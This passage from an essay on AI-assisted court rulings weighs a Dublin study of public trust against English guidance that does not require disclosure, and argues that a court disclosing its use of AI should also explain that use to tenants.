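The English position also affects how far the Dublin result applies to real courts. All three groups in the study imagined a ruling in which they knew AI had played a part. Under the current guidance, many people who lose would receive an AI-assisted ruling and never find out. The study did not measure how such people feel, but they have no reason to trust the ruling less than one a judge made without AI.

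A court that cared only about trust might therefore prefer silence to any explanation. A tenant told only that the court used AI would be in the same position as the Dublin group with the least trust and the strongest intention to appeal. The British tribunal experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that even using AI for a summary can considerably reduce trust once people know about it. But a tenant who learned about the AI months later from a newspaper might feel deceived as well as badly treated. The main reason to disclose is that tenants cannot challenge a mistake by software they don't know the court used. If a court discloses its use of AI, the Dublin result is a good reason to include an explanation in the same letter.
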